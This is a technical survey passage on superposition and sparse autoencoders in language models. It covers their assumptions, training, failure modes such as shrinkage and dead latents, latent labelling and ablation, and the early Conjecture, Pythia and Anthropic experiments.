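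Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one explanation for it. The SoLU experiment is somewhat better evidence for superposition, because performance fell when the researchers suppressed spread-out signals and recovered when normalisation let those signals back in. But it is still circumstantial, because normalisation can help training for other reasons. Barez and colleagues still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis in November 2026, and Cammarata argued that year that neurons are readable after all.

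Bricken and colleagues also noted that their one-neuron argument depends on the loss used to train language models. With squared error, a neuron that cleanly represents one feature can do as well as a polysemantic one, or better. An SAE trains on squared error, so its units are not under the same pressure to combine features. This was one reason they left the language model unchanged and looked for a dictionary of features after training.

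### What sparse autoencoders assume

An SAE takes over the toy network's description of an activation vector:

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here x is the activation vector, each d_i is a fixed direction, and f_i is the strength of feature i. The formula assumes that each feature has one direction, that its strength is the amount of that direction present, that features combine by addition, and that few features are active on any one token.

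Together, the assumptions about directions and addition make up the linear representation hypothesis. Its most famous evidence comes from word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Elhage and colleagues argued that the hypothesis should hold more widely because networks consist mostly of linear operations, and because a neuron can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction. The claim is hard to test with precision because it depends on what counts as a feature. They considered three definitions and tentatively chose to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to.

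In the toy experiments, sparsity was an assumption about the data. The assumption is plausible for language, since most tokens have nothing to do with most topics. But an SAE imposes sparsity on any activations it receives, so a sparse result does not confirm that the model's own features are sparse.

### Days of the week

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one direction. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. This definition excludes a plane in activation space that merely contains two ordinary features, such as latitude and longitude, which might vary independently, or two breeds of dog, which would never be active together.

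They found their best candidates with SAEs. An SAE needs many directions that lie close together to cover a circle, so they grouped SAE directions by similarity and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles for days and months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

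A circular feature contradicts the assumption that each feature has one direction, but not the assumption that features add. Engels and colleagues replaced each direction in the sum with a small subspace and kept the rest of the superposition hypothesis. Several SAE latents may therefore describe one feature together, and a person who reads them separately will miss the circle.

They also reported that the circle for days represents time continuously, with early hours shifted towards the previous day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers moved the activation around the circle at layer 2, later layers changed little near each of the seven days and rapidly in between. Naming a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees along the circle, about as much as an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" did. Neighbouring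 days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

The days therefore behave more like seven separate states than points on a continuous scale, which suits an SAE better than a true circle would. But they are not independent features, because their order around the circle carries information. Neighbouring days are also only about 51 degrees apart on average in that plane, whereas features in the standard account are nearly at right angles to each other.

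### Steering vectors that do not add

John Hewitt, who had earlier looked for syntax trees in BERT's vectors, made a broader criticism in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026). He studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change what it writes. Using gradient descent, he found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending only on how much of it he added. If the amount of a direction measured the strength of one feature, adding more should have produced more of the same behaviour. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards their own task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third.

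The pentagon network can produce something like the result with pairs, because directions 1 and 3 add up to a vector along direction 2. This happens even though every feature in the network is a direction and features combine by addition. The result with a single direction is harder to explain with this toy network. Adding more of one direction never makes a reading rise and then fall, so a feature that the direction has switched on stays on. A real model has many nonlinear layers after the point of intervention, and they evidently respond to the vector in a more complicated way.

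One objection is that Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, and the model may never produce them otherwise. Hewitt replied that he saw no reason to consider directions from SAEs more natural, and invited anyone who disagreed to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples. He accepted that some directions may behave linearly. His results are strong evidence that a direction's label is not a reliable guide to the effect of intervening on it. They are weaker evidence against describing ordinary activations as sums of directions, because an SAE is trained on vectors that the model does produce.

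### Interference weights

Superposition also affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) returned to the matrix WᵀW, which connects each input feature to each output feature. The task requires each feature to influence only its own output. In the pentagon, however, feature 1 also has weights of 0.309 to its two neighbours and −0.809 to the other two. These interference weights do nothing useful and exist only because five features share two dimensions. The larger ones are almost as big in magnitude as the useful weight of 1, so researchers can't tell which connections matter from size alone.

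*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) found the same thing in a trained transformer. The model had one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 entries, through which it had to connect 4,096 possible input tokens to 4,096 output scores. Multiplying the model's matrices gives the direct weight from any token to any score. For the token "IN", which occurs in words such as "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest weight went to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect the weight had on the prediction made the prediction worse. The weight did little damage because other parts of the model counteracted it.

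Tokens and output scores have known meanings, so a faulty dictionary cannot explain this example. To include the MLP, Turner and colleagues replaced it with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates an MLP's computation, and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, latents and scores. This gave about 331 million weights, over 100 times the number of parameters in the model. They then removed weights, starting with those that affected the output least. Removing 70 percent raised the loss by 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. When they kept 1 percent, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, performance dropped sharply. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped the model on average.

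This is some of the most direct evidence that superposition shapes what a trained language model computes, though the model is tiny and its residual stream unusually narrow. The result also shows a limit to what a dictionary can achieve, because even with every feature correctly identified, a person would face tens of millions of useful connections in a one-layer model, mixed with meaningless ones. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of directions would need far fewer connections, but they have not found one.

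## How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An SAE has to learn its directions from the activations alone. Vision researchers solved a version of this problem two decades before the transformer.

### Sparse coding before transformers

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why certain neurons in the visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at one position, angle and scale. They described small patches of photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns, and chose the patterns and weights to minimise

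(squared error) + λ Σ_i S(a_i)

where a_i is the weight of pattern i and S is a function that makes it costly to spread the weights over many patterns. One of the functions they tried was the absolute value. They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten nature photographs, and most of the patterns came out as short edges, although the formula does not mention edges. Principal component analysis, a standard method that looks for directions at right angles, had produced patterns that covered the whole patch and did not resemble the neurons' responses.

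Olshausen and Field also tested the method on artificial images built from components they had chosen, and it recovered those components even when they overlapped. A year later, their *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examined codes with more patterns than input dimensions, the case relevant to superposition.

Language researchers took up the method for word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that older systems assigned to each word. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) converted each 300-entry vector in GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, into one with 3,000 entries, 91 percent of them zero. To test whether the new entries made sense to people, they took one entry at a time and showed judges the four words with the highest values plus an intruder, a word with a low value. In the set "naval, industrial, technological,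 marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Across four sets of word vectors, three judges found the intruder 57 percent of the time with the original entries and 71 percent with the sparse ones, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, tested whether the vector of an ambiguous word is a sum of vectors for its meanings. They replaced each of several pairs of unrelated words in Wikipedia with a single invented word, which then had two known meanings, and trained new vectors. Their theory predicted that the invented word's vector would be an average of the two original vectors, weighted by how often each word had occurred. When they replaced only ten pairs, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

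Arora and colleagues then described every real word with at most five of about 2,000 shared directions. For "tie", the words nearest to the five directions concerned clothing, sports leagues, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera direction is presumably a mistake, as they warned that the last one or two directions for a word were often wrong. They also discarded about 100 directions that seemed meaningless.

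Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, moved from words to sentences and replaced the human judges with a formula. For each entry of the sparse vectors, they took the ten sentences with the highest values and averaged the similarity of all pairs. An entry that picked out things lying on other things, such as a cat on a suitcase, scored −2.32. Another entry, whose top sentences described goats, beach chairs and kites, scored −3.12, the same as randomly paired sentences. Sparse coding raised the average slightly, from −3 to −2.86, but the sparse vectors often did worse than the originals on other language tasks.

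Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021) learned the first dictionary for a transformer in this line of work, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. To find structure beyond what probes test for, they learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. One of its directions was strongest on the word "left". At the input, its top examples included both the verb and the side of the body, but by layer 4 they included only the verb. A classifier given only the strength of this direction identified whether "left" was a verb with an F1 score of 96.5 percent, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to tag parts of speech. Other directions were less expected, such as one for measurements followed by a conversion, as in "56 inches (140 cm)".

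### From searching to encoding

Yun and colleagues, like Olshausen and Field, ran an iterative search to find the best weights for each vector. An autoencoder replaces this search with one fixed computation that it learns in training. *Position* (2025) traces sparse autoencoders to work on images by Coates and Ng in 2011 and by Makhzani and Frey in 2014, in which some learned units responded to edges.

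To train an SAE on a language model, researchers choose one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. They run the model on a large amount of text and save the vector x for each token. Bricken and colleagues sampled 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them, so that every training step used vectors from unrelated texts. The SAE then computes

z = ReLU(W x + b)

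x̂ = c + Σ_i z_i d_i

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix W is a direction, and latent i takes the dot product of x with its row, adds its bias b_i and applies ReLU. The second line is the decoder, the weighted sum of directions d_i described earlier, with the latents' activations z_i as the strengths and c as the constant vector. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise the average of

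L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

while the language model stays frozen. The first term is the squared error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the activations, and the number λ sets its weight.

Without the penalty, a large SAE could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each entry of x two latents, one that copies the entry when it is positive and one that copies it when it is negative. Half the latents would then be active on a typical token, and they would reveal nothing beyond the original entries. The penalty discourages such a code. A vector of length one incurs a penalty of λ if it lies along a single latent's direction. If it lies halfway between two directions at right angles, each latent needs an activation of about 0.71, and the penalty rises to about 1.41λ. Training therefore moves the directions towards patterns that occur often in the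 data, so that a few latents can describe a vector.

Researchers want a small number of active latents, but that number is a poor training target because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it the same, so it provides no gradient. The L1 penalty is used instead because it does have a gradient. However, the SAE could lower this penalty without reducing the number of active latents, by doubling the length of every direction and halving all its activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

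Cunningham and colleagues also made the encoder reuse the decoder's directions, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should be about the same as the one that represents it. This halves the memory the SAE needs. Most later SAEs learn the two separately. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. He argued that they differ because the encoder must avoid reacting to similar features, while the decoder only has to represent its own.

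Bricken and colleagues tried several better algorithms for sparse coding before they settled on the autoencoder. They wanted a method that could scale to 8 billion training vectors, and they worried that a more powerful algorithm might extract features that the model itself cannot access. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case, and a language model certainly doesn't do it between two layers. An SAE has almost the same form as an MLP block, so the model can probably use the features that an SAE finds. This is a sensible argument for a weak encoder, but it does not guarantee that the SAE and the model use the same features.

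### Measuring the result

Four numbers describe a trained SAE. The dictionary size is the number of latents, which researchers often give as a multiple of the length of x. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Variance explained measures the reconstruction:

variance explained = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average vector and the sums run over all tokens. In the 1996 experiment on photographs, the error was 10 percent of the variance, so the patterns explained 90 percent.

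A reconstruction can explain most of the variance and still lose something the model needs, because a small part of the vector may matter a great deal to later layers. To check for this, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and measure how much its loss in predicting the next token rises. They usually compare the rise with the damage from setting x to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (rise with x̂) / (rise with zero)

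The main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues recovered 79 percent of the loss by this measure, and their largest recovered 94.5 percent. The percentage depends heavily on how much deleting the vector raises the loss. Suppose the SAE's reconstruction raises the loss by 0.21 nats. If deletion raises it by 1 nat, the SAE recovers 79 percent. If deletion raises it by 7 nats, the same SAE recovers 97 percent. Deleting the whole residual stream at a layer causes a similarly large rise, so a high percentage there is less impressive than it looks.

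*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that increasing λ lowers L0 but worsens the other two measures. Comparing two SAEs on reconstruction alone is therefore meaningful only if their L0 is about the same.

### Shrinkage and interference

Two dimensions are enough to show how the encoder and the penalty distort an SAE's output. Take three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart:

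d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two is −0.5. Let the encoder reuse these directions, set c to zero and let λ be 0.4.

Suppose that x = (2, 0), which is feature 1 with strength 2. With a bias of zero, the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns them into activations of 2, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but the loss is not as low as it could be. If the first latent has activation a, the loss is

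(2 − a)² + 0.4a

The loss is 0.80 at a = 2 and falls to its minimum of 0.76 at a = 1.8. In general, the best activation for a lone feature is its true strength minus λ/2. Training therefore pushes the SAE to underestimate feature strengths, a bias called shrinkage. Weak features lose the largest share of their strength. A feature of strength 2 loses a tenth, one of strength 0.3 loses two-thirds, and one of strength 0.2 or less gets an activation of zero.

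Suppose that features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, so that x = d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The dot product of x with d₁ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the second feature cancels half of the first. The dot product with d₂ is also 0.5, for the same reason. The encoder therefore returns 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1. This error is interference, and it would occur even without the penalty.

| Features present | Encoder with bias 0 | Encoder with bias −0.2 | Activations with the lowest loss |
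|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, strength 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 1.8, 0, 0 | 1.8, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2, strength 1 each | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0 |

A bias of −0.2 gives the lowest loss for the lone feature but increases the error on the pair. No other encoder of this form gets every case right. For the first latent to output 1 whether feature 1 occurs alone, with feature 2 or with feature 3, adding d₂ or d₃ to the input must not change its output. But the three directions add up to zero, so adding d₁ would not change it either. The latent would need a bias of 1 to output 1, and would then be active on every input.

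The vector does contain the information, since a search over all possible activations, with a very small penalty, finds almost exactly 1 and 1. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists this gap between a shared encoder and a separate search for each vector as one of several reasons an SAE can miss a feature. In a real residual stream, most pairs of directions overlap far less than they do here, but dozens of latents may be active at once, and their small overlaps add up.

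Shu and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey (2024) with describing shrinkage in SAEs. Most later designs, including TopK, gated and JumpReLU SAEs, remove or limit the penalty on activation size.

### Dead latents

Some latents stop activating during training. If a latent's dot product plus bias is negative for every vector in the data, ReLU always returns zero. The gradient for that latent is then also zero, so ordinary training cannot bring it back. These dead latents take up memory but describe nothing, so the dictionary is effectively smaller than its nominal size.

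Bricken and colleagues used resampling to revive latents that had not been active for many steps. At intervals, they reset the encoder directions of these latents to match vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly. This gave more usable latents for the same dictionary size.

Other latents are active, but only very rarely. When Bricken and colleagues plotted how often each latent was active, the latents in many dictionaries split into two groups. In one example, the groups centred on roughly one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the more frequent group were interpretable, and almost none in the rarer group, which seemed to be a by-product of training. Nanda's replication had no dead latents, but over half of its latents belonged to such a rare group, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. He could not work out what that direction meant,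 but it appeared again when he used a different random seed, which suggests that it comes from the model as well as from the SAE.

### Giving a latent a name

Training produces numbered latents but doesn't show what they stand for. To find out, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, collect the passages where a latent is most active, and look for what these have in common. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an interactive guide from Google, shows how a language model can do the last step by suggesting a label that fits all the passages.

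The examples that activate a latent most strongly can make its meaning look simpler than it is, as they did for neurons, so Bricken and colleagues checked the whole range of activations. When their latent for Arabic script was highly active, the text was Arabic 98 percent of the time, but when it was barely active, the text was Arabic only 25 percent of the time. They also distinguished specificity (whether the context is present when the latent is active) from sensitivity (whether the latent is active when the context is present). The top examples alone provide little evidence of specificity and none of sensitivity.

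With thousands of latents, nobody can check labels by hand. Cunningham and colleagues used an automated method that Steven Bills and co-workers at OpenAI had published in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2. It has three steps:

1. A language model receives passages on which the latent is active and writes a short description.
2. A language model receives only the description and new passages, and predicts the latent's activation on each token.
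3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means that the description is useless.

Cunningham and colleagues published the results for the first five latents in one SAE's dictionary, whose order is arbitrary. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, which are shortened slightly here.

| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
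| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, more weakly, names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

All five descriptions sound reasonable, but using the second gives slightly worse predictions than using no description at all. The main advantage of scoring is that it can test whether a stated meaning is correct, while the earlier formula for sentences could only measure whether top examples resembled one another. A description may still score low either because the latent has no single meaning or because the language model failed to find it. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in Bills's tests, GPT-4 wrote explanations nearly as good as the average human's but sometimes missed patterns that depend on the next or previous token. A high score isn't conclusive either,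 since the same description may fit several unrelated latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label based on selected examples weak evidence, and ask for tests on difficult counterexamples before treating it as well supported.

Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that labels based on what activates a latent don't describe what the latent changes in the model. They treat a latent as an encoder direction that reads from the residual stream and a decoder direction that writes to it. Multiplying the decoder direction by the model's final matrix shows which next tokens the latent promotes, without any example text. In Llama-3.1-8B, early-layer latents could mostly be understood from the tokens they read and late-layer latents from the tokens they promoted, so a label based only on inputs is most likely to mislead near the end of the model.

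### Removing and amplifying a latent

The effect of a latent on the output is a further test of its name. To ablate latent i, researchers subtract its contribution from the vector:

x′ = x − z_i d_i

Subtracting only what the SAE detected leaves everything it failed to reconstruct in place. A simpler procedure sets z_i to zero and replaces the activation with the new reconstruction, but this also deletes the reconstruction error, so the result mixes two changes. Subtraction can still leave part of a feature behind. In the two-dimensional example, an SAE with a bias of −0.2 gives x = (2, 0) an activation of 1.8, so ablation leaves (0.2, 0), a tenth of the original amount of feature 1.

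If a latent's name is right, removing the latent should change the output in a way that fits the name. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent for apostrophes, the score of "s" fell the most. Liu and Deng picked 100 latents per layer whose writing directions promoted a coherent group of tokens. They paired each with a control latent that promoted no such group but was active at the same position and made a contribution of the same size. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the chosen latent changed the score of its top token more than removing the control did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The effect of removing these latents therefore depended on their direction as well as the size of their contribution. Only about a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma 2 models Liu and Deng studied met their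 criteria for a coherent group, though the thresholds were partly a matter of judgement.

In steering, researchers raise a latent's activation, sometimes to the highest value they have seen in the data, and let the model continue writing. Raising a latent labelled "cats" should make the model write about cats. This is the most vivid way to demonstrate a label, but probably also the easiest to overrate, because a large increase can take the activations outside the range the model normally produces. The effect of Hewitt's steering vectors changed with their strength, which is a reason to test several strengths.

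Even a precise edit with the expected result may not show how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and co-workers in which the edited direction had two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed the signal from the first part to the second, changing the answer by a route the model did not normally use. Conversely, removing a latent that the model uses may change nothing if the model has another route to the same answer.

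### Why a low loss is not enough

The loss is lower when reconstruction is accurate and activations are small, and an SAE can achieve both with directions that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model represents two features along directions at right angles, and the features usually occur together, each with strength 1. At λ = 0.4, an SAE with one latent for each feature has a loss of 0.72 after shrinkage. If an SAE instead has a single latent halfway between them, the latent's activation is about 1.21 and the loss is 0.53. If the features rarely occur apart, training favors the single latent. That latent matches neither feature, but it may still look interpretable because the passages that activate it all contain the same combination.

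Researchers can count such failures using artificial data. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 known features in which an SAE that kept 20 latents active per vector recovered 98.4 percent of the features, while one that kept 50 recovered 23.4 percent. Allowing more active latents makes reconstruction easier, so choosing by reconstruction alone would have favoured the worse setting. With a language model, nobody knows how many features are present on a typical token, so nobody knows which setting is right.

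Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure how well an SAE was working, but did not find one. They tried the total information needed to describe the SAE and the activations together, but this often favoured dictionaries with hundreds of active latents per token. They instead judged SAEs by reading latents by hand, checking how often latents were active, measuring reconstruction error and running tests on toy models.

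Readable latents may reflect the text more than the model. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an SAE on the result, the SAE still learned latents for single words such as "file" and "nature". They put more trust in the effects of latents on the output, because the SAE never sees the output during training. A latent that responds to Arabic, for example, is more likely to reflect the model if it also raises the probability of Arabic characters.

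## The 2022 and 2023 experiments on small language models

Researchers can check whether an SAE finds the right features if they choose the features themselves. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, at the AI safety company Conjecture, did this to test whether a simple SAE could separate features in superposition. They described the work in *Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*, an interim report from December 2022, three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*.

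### Recovering known features from artificial data

Sharkey and his co-authors drew 512 random directions in a space with 256 dimensions. They built each artificial activation vector by adding up about five of these directions, each with a random strength between 0 and 1, and made some features more common than others. The SAE received only the finished vectors. To see how well its directions matched the original ones, they calculated the mean max cosine similarity:

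MMCS = (1/G) Σ_k max_i cos(g_k, d_i)

where the g_k are the G original directions and the d_i are the SAE's. For each original direction, the formula takes the most similar direction in the dictionary, and then it averages these similarities. A score of 1 means that the SAE found every feature.

With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE recovered almost all of the directions. Penalties across about a tenfold range worked, as did dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought that an SAE might reconstruct the vectors well using the wrong directions. That did happen when the penalty was too weak. The data were fairly easy, with only twice as many features as dimensions. The researchers did not vary how strongly features co-occurred, although strong co-occurrence can lead an SAE to merge two features into one latent.

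The true feature directions in a language model are unknown, so Sharkey and colleagues looked for signs of success that they could measure without them. In the artificial data, dead latents appeared mainly once the dictionary had more latents than there were features. Dictionaries of different sizes also agreed most closely when the smaller one was the right size, because dictionaries can be wrong in many different ways but must resemble each other if they are correct.

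Neither sign appeared when they trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. Even a dictionary of 102,400 latents had no dead ones, and the similarity between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. At face value, this suggested that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream had more than 100,000 features. The researchers called the evidence very weak, but Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because many readers took it too seriously. He suspected the SAEs had not trained long enough.

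He also regretted that the team had divided the sparsity penalty in the loss by the number of latents, which made the penalty for the same activations 100 times smaller in a dictionary of 102,400 latents than in one of 1,024. This probably explains why larger dictionaries had seemed to need larger penalties in the artificial data.

In *Minor sparse coding update* (2023), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried a much smaller language model, with 16 entries in its residual stream and 64 neurons per MLP. The results looked much more like those from artificial data. Others repeated the artificial-data experiment with their own code. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) describes one replication and mentions another by Trenton Bricken, who soon became the first author of Anthropic's study. By mid-2023, researchers had good evidence that SAEs could recover features that fit the superposition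 hypothesis, but little evidence that a useful language model's features did fit it.

### SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia

Sharkey supervised the next project, in which Cunningham and his co-authors studied Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. They published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. They trained most of their SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M, which has six layers and vectors with 512 entries, and Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and vectors with 1,024 entries. Training each SAE used between 5 and 50 million vectors and took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The dictionaries had between half and eight times as many latents as the vectors had entries.

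For the main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used dictionaries with twice as many latents as entries. They scored 150 latents per layer with the automated method described earlier, and did the same for four alternatives:

- the individual entries of the residual stream (the default basis)
- random directions
- principal component analysis (PCA)
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the activations are as far as possible from a bell curve

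GPT-4 wrote a description of each direction from five passages that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the direction's activations on five more such passages and five random ones.

In the early layers of Pythia-70M, SAE latents scored far higher than every alternative. This advantage shrank with depth, and by layer 4 ICA did about as well. In the last layer, the SAE was barely ahead. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that latents in later layers may represent more complex things, or that the text that activates them may describe them less well than their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was given no information about.

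Individual entries of the residual stream scored no better than random directions, as expected if the stream has no privileged basis, so they were an easy baseline to beat. ICA was a stronger baseline. It was trained on only about 4 million vectors because it converges slowly, and a comment on the forum post *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions* (2023) left open whether more data would have improved its scores.

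Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the comparison was unfair in two other ways. When they scored descriptions on random passages only, all the scores fell considerably, but the SAE stayed ahead, especially in early layers. They also limited PCA and ICA to the same number of active directions per token as the SAE, which closed only a small part of the gap.

Dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, whose main advantage was that they reconstructed the vectors more accurately. The scores therefore support the claim that SAEs find describable directions, but they provide little evidence about superposition, which requires more features than dimensions.

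### Changing the name in a sentence

Scores based on text do not show whether the model uses a direction. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried to change the model's answer in a task called indirect object identification. In one example, Alice and Bob go to a store, Alice gives a snack to someone, and the model has to name Bob as the recipient.

They ran Pythia-410M on a second version of the sentence, with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and saved the latents' activations at layer 11. They then ran the original sentence and changed the residual stream at every token:

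x′ = x + Σ_(i in F) (z̄_i − z_i) d_i

Here z_i is a latent's activation in the original sentence, z̄_i is its activation in the Vanessa version, and F is the set of latents they chose to change. If F contains everything relevant, the model should make the same predictions as it does for the Vanessa version. They measured the remaining difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. An automatic search over 50 examples ranked the latents by how much each one reduced the difference.

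Changing SAE latents brought the predictions as close to the target as changing PCA directions did, but with fewer changes and smaller edits to the vector. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. But sparser dictionaries reconstruct vectors less accurately, so their best results remained further from the target.

This is better evidence than the scores because it concerns the model's behaviour. However, it comes from one simple task, and the comparison left out ICA. Cunningham and colleagues expected similar results on other tasks, since the SAE's training was unrelated to this one, but said they needed more work to confirm it.

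### The apostrophe latent

One latent, number 556, was active almost only on apostrophes, though its weaker activations included other punctuation. It was not active on every apostrophe. A second latent was active on the apostrophes in "I'll" and "we'll", and a third on those in "don't" and "won't". By contrast, the entry of the residual stream that best matched apostrophes responded to them mainly at its highest values and to unrelated tokens at lower ones.

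When the researchers removed latent 556, the score of "s" dropped, which makes sense for a model that has just read "let'" and is about to finish "let's". But the removal lowered the scores of about 12,000 tokens, and the published chart shows only drops of more than 0.1. The name "apostrophe latent" describes the latent's main effect and leaves out many small ones.

Because Pythia has several layers, Cunningham and colleagues could also study how latents in earlier layers activate a later one. They chose a last-layer latent that predicts a closing bracket and collected 20 passages in which it was at least half as active as its maximum. They then removed each latent in the previous layer in turn and noted which removals weakened the bracket latent most. They repeated this for earlier layers to build a tree of latents. The tree resembles the circuits that earlier researchers had traced between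 neurons, except that each node is a direction in the residual stream.

The tree cannot be a complete account of the model, because the SAEs left out much of the information the model uses. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so this mean fell from 4 to 2.5 percent. The loss rose by 0.47 nats, slightly more than the 0.4 nats by which in-context learning lowered the loss of models in the induction-head experiments.

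There was also no obvious best setting for the sparsity penalty. As Cunningham and colleagues increased it, sparsity improved and reconstruction worsened smoothly, with no bend in the curve to suggest that the SAE had reached the true number of active features. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up the activations.

### Anthropic's one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023, a few weeks after the Pythia study. They used a transformer with one layer, 512 MLP neurons and a residual stream of 128 entries, and trained their SAEs on the neurons' outputs rather than on the residual stream. A model this small takes little compute to train for a long time. Its MLP also affects the output scores almost linearly, so one can estimate a latent's effect on every token's score directly from the weights.

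The dictionaries ranged from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072. Bricken and colleagues focused on one with 4,096. They set aside the 168 latents that were never active in 100 million tokens and the 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million.

Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated a sample of the remaining latents and the neurons without knowing which was which. He wrote an interpretation of each one and gave it up to 14 points, based on his confidence in it, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text and the promoted tokens. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, to avoid the weakness of the earlier SoLU ratings, which had considered only the strongest activations. He rated 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons.

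The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means the rater could not guess what a typical neuron stood for. The scoring rules probably don't explain such a large difference. But the scores are one person's judgement, and an experienced rater may be able to tell latents from neurons by how they look.

Latents were also easier than neurons for Anthropic's language model Claude to describe. In a further test, Claude used a description of what activates a latent or neuron to judge which tokens it makes more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

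### The latent for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues studied four latents in particular detail, for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A simple program can recognise each of these kinds of text, but could not check a latent for, say, fantasy games. They chose the four for this reason and acknowledged that it made the examples unrepresentative.

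Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the Arabic latent was active. The latent's activation correlated at 0.74 with a computed score for Arabic script. It was inactive on some Arabic tokens, including several instances of the prefix "al-", but another latent was active on exactly those.

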